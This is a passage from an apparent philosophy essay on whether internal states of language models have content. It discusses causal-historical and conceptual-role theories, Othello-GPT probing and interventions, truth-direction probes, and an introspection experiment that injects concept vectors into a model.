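The reflection preserves every distance because (180° − θ₁) − (180° − θ₂) = θ₂ − θ₁. It swaps orange, which is halfway between red and yellow, with yellowish green, which is halfway between green and yellow. So if all we know is that the states have the same arrangement as the hues, the state for "red" could just as well be about green.

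The space of colours people can see isn't perfectly symmetrical, so a more detailed comparison could rule out this reflection. But by Newman's theorem, which also underlies the permutation argument, any large enough collection of things has relations with the same irregular structure. A more accurate match would therefore reduce the number of ways to pair the model's states with colours, but it couldn't show that the states are about colours at all.

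Probes don't remove this difficulty, because the researcher decides what they should predict. If the formula *w* · *h* + *b* predicts a place's longitude from an activation *h*, then −*w* · *h* − *b* predicts the longitude with east and west swapped, and its errors are equally large. The *R*² of 0.988 reported in the Manhattan study would be the same for a mirror image of the map.

A few connections with actual colours would settle which colours the words stand for. Piantadosi and Hill cite an experiment by Patel and Pavlick in which language models needed only a few examples to align their colour words with a real colour space. On the reflected circle, one example would be enough, unless it was yellow or blue. But the experiment's examples paired words with numbers for colours, so they helped only because people had already agreed which colours the numbers stand for. In ordinary training,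 the text is itself connected with colours, because people who could see them wrote it.

### Functions acquired in training

Coelho Mollo and Millière base their theory on this connection with the world. They object that relations between representations can't give them content on their own. Connecting "dog" with "pet" and "furry" helps only if those words already have content, and connecting them with further words raises the same problem again. They allow an exception for words such as "and".

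They first circulated their theory in 2023 and published the final version in February 2026. It sets two conditions for a model's state to be about something. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and training must have selected the state because it carried that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think models can easily meet the first condition, because the people who wrote the training text were responding to the world. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because of what other people have said and written. A model trained only on text depends on what people have written for everything, which is an important difference, but they don't think it prevents the model's states from carrying information.

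The second condition is harder to meet, because the immediate task in training is to predict tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the later training with human feedback. Suppose judges are asked to choose the more accurate of two answers, one giving Canberra as the capital of Australia and the other giving Sydney. They choose Canberra, and the training program makes that answer more probable relative to the other. Over many such comparisons, training tends to preserve states that help to produce true answers. Since the truth of these answers depends on the world and not just on text, Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the states acquire the function of carrying information about the world, which means they can also misrepresent it.

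Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes have the same result. Researchers trained a model, Othello-GPT, only to predict moves in records of the board game Othello. They found that its activations encoded whether each square was empty, held by the player about to move or held by the opponent. When they changed the encoded owner of a square, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière infer that training favoured these states because tracking the board is a good way to predict moves. They expect this to happen less often with ordinary text, which has few rules as strict as those of a game.

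Grindrod objects that it would be odd for a relatively minor stage of training to determine whether a model's states have content, since models are already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how well a system performs is a separate question from whether its states have content. A frog's visual system has states with content, although a frog can do nothing nearly as impressive as writing an essay. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory depend heavily on what the judges' assessments select for.

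### Judges and frogs

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that training on judges' preferences selects for the wrong thing. Frogs that snap at shadows go hungry, so the world itself corrects the species over many generations. A language model has to satisfy judges who read its output. The judges know about the world, but the model receives only a signal about which texts they preferred. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection with the world derives from that of the judges.

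The distinction between selecting a ball for its size and selecting it for its colour helps make this objection more precise. If most judges believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour states that led to "Sydney". Frogs have no such judges, and snapping at shadows would leave them hungry however many of them did it. Training of this kind therefore seems to select for agreement with the judges, so the model's states track the truth only as far as the judges do.

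Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the judges usually approve of an answer because it is true, particularly if they look it up. The reply is stronger when the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For example, developers also train models to write programs that have to pass tests, and a faulty program may fail whatever anyone thinks of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière now point to systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on language together with images, the robot's bodily states and its actions. Some of these systems' states survive training because they help to choose actions that succeed. Cojocariu's objection is therefore strongest against a chatbot that has learned only from text and readers' opinions.

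Cojocariu's second objection is that having causes in the world isn't the same as being in contact with it. If a fly disappears, the frog's detector stops responding, whereas a model can process the word "fire" when nothing is burning. He imagines people who settle on Mars and take a language model with them. They soon stop thinking of "outside" as a place to get fresh air, because going out without protection would kill them. But the model may keep suggesting a breath of fresh air until it has learned from text the settlers write.

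This example shows that the model is out of date, which it can be only if it has content. A settler who had slept through the journey might make the same suggestion, and she would have a false belief about Mars because she had formed her habits on Earth. People's beliefs about Balzac don't change with what Balzac is doing now, either. Cojocariu would answer that people have other thoughts that do depend on direct contact, and that they learn words like "dog" by meeting dogs. That may well be true of people, but he needs a further argument that nothing could acquire content in another order, and on his own account this early contact involves no content either.

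He also compares a model's states to a computer-generated picture of a cat, which he says resembles a photograph but has no causal contact with any cat. The comparison is misleading because a program that generates such pictures has normally learned from photographs of real cats, so cats are among the causes of the picture, even if no particular cat is.

### What is left for roles to do

If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about training, roles inside a model are not enough for content. They imagine an untrained model whose parameters match those of a trained one by coincidence. Its states would have all the same connections, including any that led from Dallas through Texas to Austin, but on their view the states would be about nothing because they would have no training history. A theorist who explained content by short-armed roles alone would have to say that the two models' states have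 the same content. Block could say that they share one factor in meaning and differ in the other.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think roles still matter because a system must also use the information its states carry. If carrying information were enough, there would be far too many representations, since every effect carries some information about its causes. The map of Manhattan shows that information about location is available, while replacing Texas with California shows that the model uses the state the researchers changed. So the causal-historical theory includes at least part of what interested conceptual role theorists.

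Rhee thinks relations between words also play a more important part. A causal history may connect the word "Paris" with a city, but it doesn't explain how a model uses the right facts in a particular conversation. The word's history in the training text leads back to both Paris in France and Paris in Texas. The words around it affect which facts the model uses next, and so help determine which city the later activations are about. According to Rhee, a model can acquire reference only through relations of this kind, because people's dealings with the world have left traces in how words are related. A causal theorist could answer that the later activations for the two cities have different histories. But she would probably have to look at how the model uses those activations to tell which histories are relevant.

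Conceptual roles are more clearly useful in the case of the eastern places and British spellings. Suppose a probe can predict longitude from some direction in a model's activations. The model may be representing how far east a place is, or how likely people there are to write "centred". The training text may not be enough to tell which, because a state that tracked either would tend to track the other, and it could have been useful for both reasons. Researchers could change the activation in that direction and look at the effects. They would have a reason to think the state was about location if the model changed its answer about which of two towns was further east but kept the same spelling, and a reason to think it was about varieties of English if only the spelling changed.

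The experiment can distinguish these possibilities only if the words "east" and "centred" already have their own connections with the world, so roles would help to select between contents that other relations had made available. If both the answer and the spelling changed, however, the state might be about something that people have no single concept for. Coelho Mollo and Millière take this possibility seriously because training may reward a model for tracking features of the world that people have had no reason to distinguish.

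## Whether either theory reaches a model's internal states

Researchers who change one direction in a model's activations may learn whether it has to do with location or with spelling. They usually report such a result by giving the activation a content, such as a longitude, or a black disc on a certain square. It isn't obvious that interpretationism or conceptual role semantics supports these reports, since philosophers designed both theories for thinkers and their thoughts. One can put this doubt as an argument, the mismatch argument:

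1. Interpretationists and conceptual role theorists explain the content of a rational subject's attitudes, and of the concepts that make up those attitudes.
2. A single activation is not an attitude of a rational subject, or a concept in one.
3. So neither theory, as it stands, gives an activation content.

The conclusion is compatible with activations having content, since they might still have it under a causal or teleological theory. The argument also doesn't depend on whether models have beliefs. Step 2 could be true of every activation in a model even if the model had many beliefs, as with the chess program that wanted to get its queen out early.

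### Could an activation be a belief?

An activation might be the state that a model's belief consists in, even though the activation doesn't itself believe anything. None of Anna's neurons believes that Rex is asleep, but Anna does, and her belief consists in a sentence in Block's belief box. If a model's belief consisted in an activation in the same way, the activation would have the same content as the belief. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) suggests a similar view. A network's parameters would store the kind of belief that a person has even when she is asleep, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and an activation would correspond to a judgement made at a particular moment.

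If some activations are like this, step 2 is false of them. But a theorist has to show that a given activation has the role of a belief. Chalmers imagines a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. It could be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. Even identifying the complete proposition wouldn't show that the system believes it, because a system can treat the same proposition as a fact, a goal or a supposition.

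Chalmers also describes a looser notion, the generalised propositional attitude. It covers a mouse's map-like representation of places, and even the states of a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. A system needs no mind to have such attitudes, so an activation that encodes the position of a disc could easily be one. But both theories are about subjects that weigh evidence or draw inferences, and a thermostat does neither. So although the looser notion makes step 2 easier to reject, it also covers states that neither theory does much to explain.

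### Reading a board out of a network

Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, is a good test case because researchers know exactly what there is to represent. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the middle. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network only on lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memory can't explain this accuracy, because the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02% when they removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible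 first moves, from the training data.

Li and colleagues looked for the board inside the network by recording its activations during many games. They then trained a probe to predict, from an activation alone, whether a given square was empty, black or white. A linear probe takes the dot product of the activation with one direction for each label and chooses the label with the highest score. Linear probes mislabeled more than 20% of squares. Non-linear probes, themselves small neural networks, mislabeled as few as 1.7%. On an untrained network, the error rate of non-linear probes was about 25%.

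A non-linear probe can do some of the calculation itself. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the probe might have learned the rules of Othello during its own training and worked out the board position from activations that recorded only the list of moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern.

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information the probe detects. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output indicated a different board, for example one with a black disc on E6 instead of a white one, and then let the network finish its computation. Its predictions fitted the altered board even when no legal game could have led to it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) accordingly describes the network as first updating its model of the board and then using that model to predict legal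 moves.

### "Black" or "mine"

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of labelling it black or white.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
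|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let *s* be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. Then the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is if

*m* = *c* × *s* = +1.

Suppose the network encodes *m* along some direction. A linear probe can read *m*, but it can't recover the colour, because the colour is the product of *m* and *s* and the probe can only compute weighted sums. Any direction that gives the right colour on Black's turns gives the wrong one on White's. The probe can still distinguish filled squares from empty ones. On average over a game, about 53% of squares are filled, so a probe that identified every empty square and got the colour of half the discs right would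 be correct on 47 + 53/2 = 73.5% of squares, close to the 75.0% that Nanda and colleagues report.

The new labels also made interventions simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues just added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors in the model's predictions, measured against the legal moves on the altered board, from 2.723 to 0.10.

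Nanda and colleagues discovered that the network distinguishes the current player's discs from the opponent's, rather than just finding a better label for its activations. If the direction represented black discs, the network would be wrong about the colour of every disc on each of White's turns, yet it goes on predicting legal moves. No sensible interpreter would choose that description. The direction's role also counts against it, because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) observes, one can work out the legal moves just by knowing whose discs are whose.

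But more than one description fits the same distinction. "Mine" suggests a player who has taken a side, whereas the network predicts moves for both sides in turn. "Same colour as the side to move" would fit the results equally well. It isn't even clear that the activations are about discs, since a program generated the 20 million games and nobody placed any discs on a board.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that we can find an Othello board in the network only by using bridge principles, which include a convention about which square each move token names. Suppose we rotate the convention by 180 degrees, so that the token "C5" names F4 and "D6" names E3. The rotation doesn't change the starting position or the rules, so every legal game is still legal. As with the mirror image of the Manhattan map, a probe with rotated labels would be exactly as accurate,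 and interventions would work just as well. The only reason to say that an activation concerns C5 is that people use "C5" for that square. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board. This makes it less likely that the features are a quirk of one network, but we could rotate the labels for all seven.

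### Treating the parts as simple agents

An interpretationist might try to apply the theory to activations by interpreting a network's parts. In *Brainstorms*, Dennett proposed that we explain an intelligent system as a team of less intelligent ones, and each of these as a team of still simpler ones, until the members are so simple that a machine could replace them. Othello-GPT's attention heads look like suitable members, since Nanda and colleagues found some that draw only on one player's moves and others that draw only on the opponent's. We could describe such a head as an agent that wants to track one side's moves, and a vector it produces as its report that this side has played on A4.

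This description has to pass the test that Dennett applies to a lectern. A programmer could predict the head's output at least as well by saying that it copies information from every second move. The head has only one way of doing its job, so we gain nothing by supposing that it has a goal and chooses how to reach it.

It is also unclear what the head's beliefs would be about. Dennett's rule limits them to what the head's experience has made available, and an attention head receives only vectors from earlier in the network. To interpret its output as a report about A4, we must already take those vectors to represent moves on a board. We could explain their content by interpreting earlier parts of the network, but this leads back to the tokens, which name squares only because people use them that way. So this extension traces content from one part of the network to another without explaining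 where it came from.

### Roles without a reasoner

The corresponding extension of conceptual role semantics drops the reference to what a thinker accepts. An activation's role is then its causes and effects within the network's computation. This version does apply to single activations, and interventions are a good way to investigate these roles.

The roles may be untidy. Nanda and colleagues found another direction in Othello-GPT for discs that have just changed colour. When they subtracted this direction for one such disc, the predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal if the disc hadn't flipped, and the average number of errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486. So two directions affect the predictions in overlapping ways. From about the middle of the game, the network also sometimes computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Its representation of the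 complete board therefore can't be the source of all those predictions, although changing that representation still changes what the network predicts.

A more serious difficulty is that these roles inside the network are like the role of the plus sign in Block's computer, which made no claims and drew no conclusions. They also fit the rotated board as well as the ordinary one. To rule out the rotated board, a theorist has to mention how people use the names of the squares, or what carries information about what. Chalmers observes that philosophers increasingly combine *information* (what a state correlates with) and *use* (what it leads to). Roles inside the network supply only use, which Coelho Mollo and Millière already include in their theory without requiring a rational subject.

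### Four conditions for a belief-like state

The mismatch argument would be weaker if something in a language model worked like a belief box. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask whether a model might internally tag sentences as true or false and use the tags in generating text. They propose four conditions that such a representation should meet, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

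| Condition | What it requires | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The tags are mostly correct on subjects where the model should know the answers | Interpretationism: Davidson's principle of charity |
| Coherence | The tags are consistent, survive rewording, and extend to "and", "or" and "not" | Mainly interpretationism, though consistency also concerns a state's role in inference |
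| Uniformity | The same method of reading the tags works for every subject | Practical convenience |
| Use | The model relies on the tags, as it would on beliefs, in producing its output | Conceptual role semantics, and any theory on which beliefs guide action |

Lewis's version of charity would require a model's beliefs to be reasonable given its evidence, rather than true. Herrmann and Levinstein find this version philosophically attractive, but they choose accuracy because accuracy is much easier to test. It is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on most of the good text on the internet.

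Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes to separate true sentences from false ones and judged them by accuracy alone. The results were impressive, but the sentences contained no negations. Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. So the probes had not detected truth in general. Negations are easy to add, but it is harder to rule out that a probe detects a property such as *true and easy to check online* or *believed by most Westerners*, because these agree with truth on nearly every sentence whose truth is beyond dispute.

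Collin Burns and colleagues relied mainly on coherence, which researchers can test without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent set of tags should mark it as either even or odd. However, coherent tags can still be false. The sentences that are true in a carefully written novel are as consistent with one another as the sentences that are actually true. A weaker test would require only that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to one, and a probe that swapped "true" and "false" throughout would pass it. Including conjunctions would expose the swap, because the swap would make "and" behave like "or", as it did in the gate with two readings.

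The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false sentences could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, but they later argued that sufficiently large models have a clear linear structure for truth. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, also discuss work by Bürger and colleagues, who describe two directions, one for truth in general and another that depends on whether the sentence is negated.

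Two such directions could explain why the earlier probes failed. Let *t* be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let *n* be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that the sentence shifts the model's activation by

*t* **g** + *t n* **p**,

where **g** is the general direction and **p** is the one that depends on negation. A probe that has seen only affirmative sentences will learn the direction **g** + **p**. On negated sentences, the difference between true and false is proportional to **g** − **p**, and the probe's score for it is proportional to

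(**g** + **p**) · (**g** − **p**) = |**g**|² − |**p**|².

If **g** and **p** are equally long, this is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If **p** is longer, the probe gets most negated sentences wrong. Finding **g** by itself could avoid the problem, and Bürger and colleagues report that **g** generalises to new topics.

Use is the hardest condition to test. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true, and altered the supposed truth direction to see whether the answer changed. This shows that the direction affects what the model *calls* true, but a belief should also affect other things. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model what to take outside in the rain. If researchers shifted the model's internal truth tag for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella. But we can't say in general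 what a belief should make a model do without knowing what the model is trying to do, since true beliefs are as useful for deceiving people as for informing them. Friedman and Duede report that Goldstein and Levinstein find the recent evidence on use unclear, and conclude that there is still no consensus about whether language models have beliefs.

If future probes met all four conditions, a conceptual role theorist would have something in the model that counts as acceptance, which Harman's rule for "and" requires. But the tags would show only that the model accepts "Paris is in France", not what makes the sentence, or the activations it produces, about Paris. Block treated these as separate questions. The researchers answer the second by reading the sentence as English, which they must do to decide whether a tag is accurate.

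### Logging a system's thoughts

Chalmers's programme is more ambitious. Lewis asked how Karl's physical states determine what he believes and wants. Chalmers asks how an AI system's computational states, together with the relevant facts about its surroundings, determine its attitudes. He hopes researchers will eventually build a thought logger, a program that lists a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess player, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

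Some existing methods produce fragments of such a log. Feng and colleagues trained one probe to detect names, another to detect countries, and a third to determine which name goes with which country. Together, the probes can recover from a model's activations that Greg lives in Italy, not just that the text mentions Greg and Italy. Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also generated advice to fly to Rome for people who wanted to see the tower. But when later researchers prompted it with the beginning of a sentence about a tower in Rome, it didn't supply "the Eiffel Tower". An interpreter who ascribed to the model the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would have expected it to supply the name.

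None of these methods is good at finding goals. A probe needs examples with known answers. It is easy to label a sentence as true, but nobody has an independent list of what a model wants.

Chalmers's programme doesn't require each entry in the log to match an activation. He accepts that a network could have beliefs and desires even if it isn't built around them, and a successful logger might infer them from thousands of activations together with the system's behaviour. Like Lewis, he can use internal facts as evidence about what the whole system believes. His programme is therefore compatible with the mismatch argument. A log entry about Paris would assign content to an attitude of the whole system, and a researcher would need a further reason to assign the same content to one activation.

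### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede think researchers start the search for attitudes inside models in the wrong way, by listing the features of a belief and looking for an internal state that has them. Other states may have the same features. For example, a barrister may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she says in court and has to be consistent with her other assumptions, so it could meet most of the conditions for belief. It differs from belief in that she would stop assuming his innocence if she had to decide whether to lend him her car. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can detect this difference.

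Friedman and Duede draw a lesson from neuroscience research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects in the dark with an electric field. Researchers had studied these fish by applying signals to the whole body. By observing the fish catching prey, they learned that whole-body signals were mostly for communication and that prey affected only a small part of the field. When they applied signals to a similarly small part, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede likewise want researchers to study language models as participants in conversations, varying the prompts, the available tools and how much of the earlier conversation the model receives.

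They are right that behaviour has to play some part. Even the Othello interventions were judged by the moves the network then predicted. But their example gives no reason to set probes aside. A researcher could tell a model in one conversation that a mistake would be harmless and in another that it would be fatal, then check whether the truth tag changes along with the answer. If only the answer changed, that would suggest that the model had kept its belief and become more cautious about acting on it. Blockhead is also a reason to keep examining a model's internal states.

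The distinction between belief and acceptance concerns the kind of attitude, and the barrister can believe or accept the same claim. More varied conversations wouldn't show whether a text-only model's sentences are about Berdychiv or about two rivers. We could learn a lot about what a model will do from Friedman and Duede's approach, and they recommend it partly because researchers can use it without settling whether models have mental states in the traditional sense. The approach therefore doesn't explain what gives an activation its content.

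### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan would question whether we need such an account. In "How to Think about Mental Content" (2014), she argues that a computational theory explains a mechanism by specifying the mathematical function it computes. A theory of early vision might describe certain cells as computing a function of light intensities. When scientists add that the cells represent edges, they give what Egan calls a gloss, which connects the mathematics to the task they want to explain, such as seeing objects in an animal's normal surroundings. Which gloss is appropriate depends partly on what they are trying to explain.

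This fits the Othello experiments rather well. Researchers can describe in purely mathematical terms which vectors the network computes and what happens when they add another vector. They use "mine" and "C5" to help readers see how those computations produce legal moves. Someone using the network to teach people the game might prefer "black" and "white", and could convert between the two descriptions by keeping track of whose turn it is.

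Even if the contents are a gloss, some glosses are better than others. A researcher who thought that the "mine" direction stood for black discs would make the wrong intervention on half of all turns. Egan can explain this, because on her view a gloss has to fit the function that the network computes. But her view leaves little room for underived content in an activation. If "my disc on C5" is part of an explanation that researchers give for their own purposes, the activation doesn't have that content apart from the explanation.

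An opponent could reply that the mathematical description also depends on a choice. The circuit that added two numbers on one reading computed *x* + *y* + 1 on another. If we need a gloss to say that a network represents discs, we may also need one to say which numbers its voltages stand for. Egan would have to explain why the mathematical content is more secure, perhaps by appealing to the circuit's connections with things outside it. For a trained language model, the most cautious conclusion is that a gloss is enough for most of what researchers do with probes. To claim more for an activation, we need a reason that doesn't depend on what researchers find useful, such as a function the activation acquired in training.

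### Reports from the model itself

So far, only researchers have said what an activation is about. It might matter if the model could say this itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether a model can. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", they recorded the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted its average activations for other words. They then told the model that they might inject a thought into it, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

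Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength the researchers found. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought.

The researchers used several controls to rule out simpler explanations:

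- *The vectors might make the model say yes to anything.* When the researchers injected the same vectors during unrelated questions to which the right answer was no, the model didn't say yes more often.
- *The model might claim to detect a thought as a way of getting to talk about bread.* The researchers changed the prompt so that it could choose a concept to talk about even if it detected nothing. It still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.
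- *Any disturbance might have the same effect.* Random vectors had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then the model reported an injection on only 9 of 100 trials.

The model did much worse when the researchers just asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual. It said yes more often when they had injected a concept, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the concept.

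These results are good evidence that the model's reports sometimes depend on its internal states in the right way. The researchers also wanted to know whether the model represents that it is having a certain thought, or is just more inclined to say "bread". Asking a yes-or-no question makes the second explanation less likely, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown such a representation directly.

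Even if the model does have one, this wouldn't settle what the injected state is about, because the same question arises about the report. The word "bread" in the report means bread in English, and the vector came from prompts that contained the word. In a community like Hattiangadi and Schoubye's, where "bread" meant stones, an identical model would give the same report. An interpretationist who relied on the model's judgements about its own states would also be reasoning in a circle.

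However, a state gains a further role when the model has access to it. A V1 neuron affects what Anna sees, but she can't report what it is doing. If a model could reliably report a state, reason about it and correct it, the state would take part in what the whole system does, and it would be harder to assign it only to a part. That would count against step 2 of the mismatch argument. But the experiment injected single concepts, such as *bread* or *betrayal*, and having a concept in mind doesn't amount to believing anything about it. A closer test would inject a truth tag for the sentence "The shop is shut", then check whether the model reports believing that the shop is shut and also stops advising people to go there.
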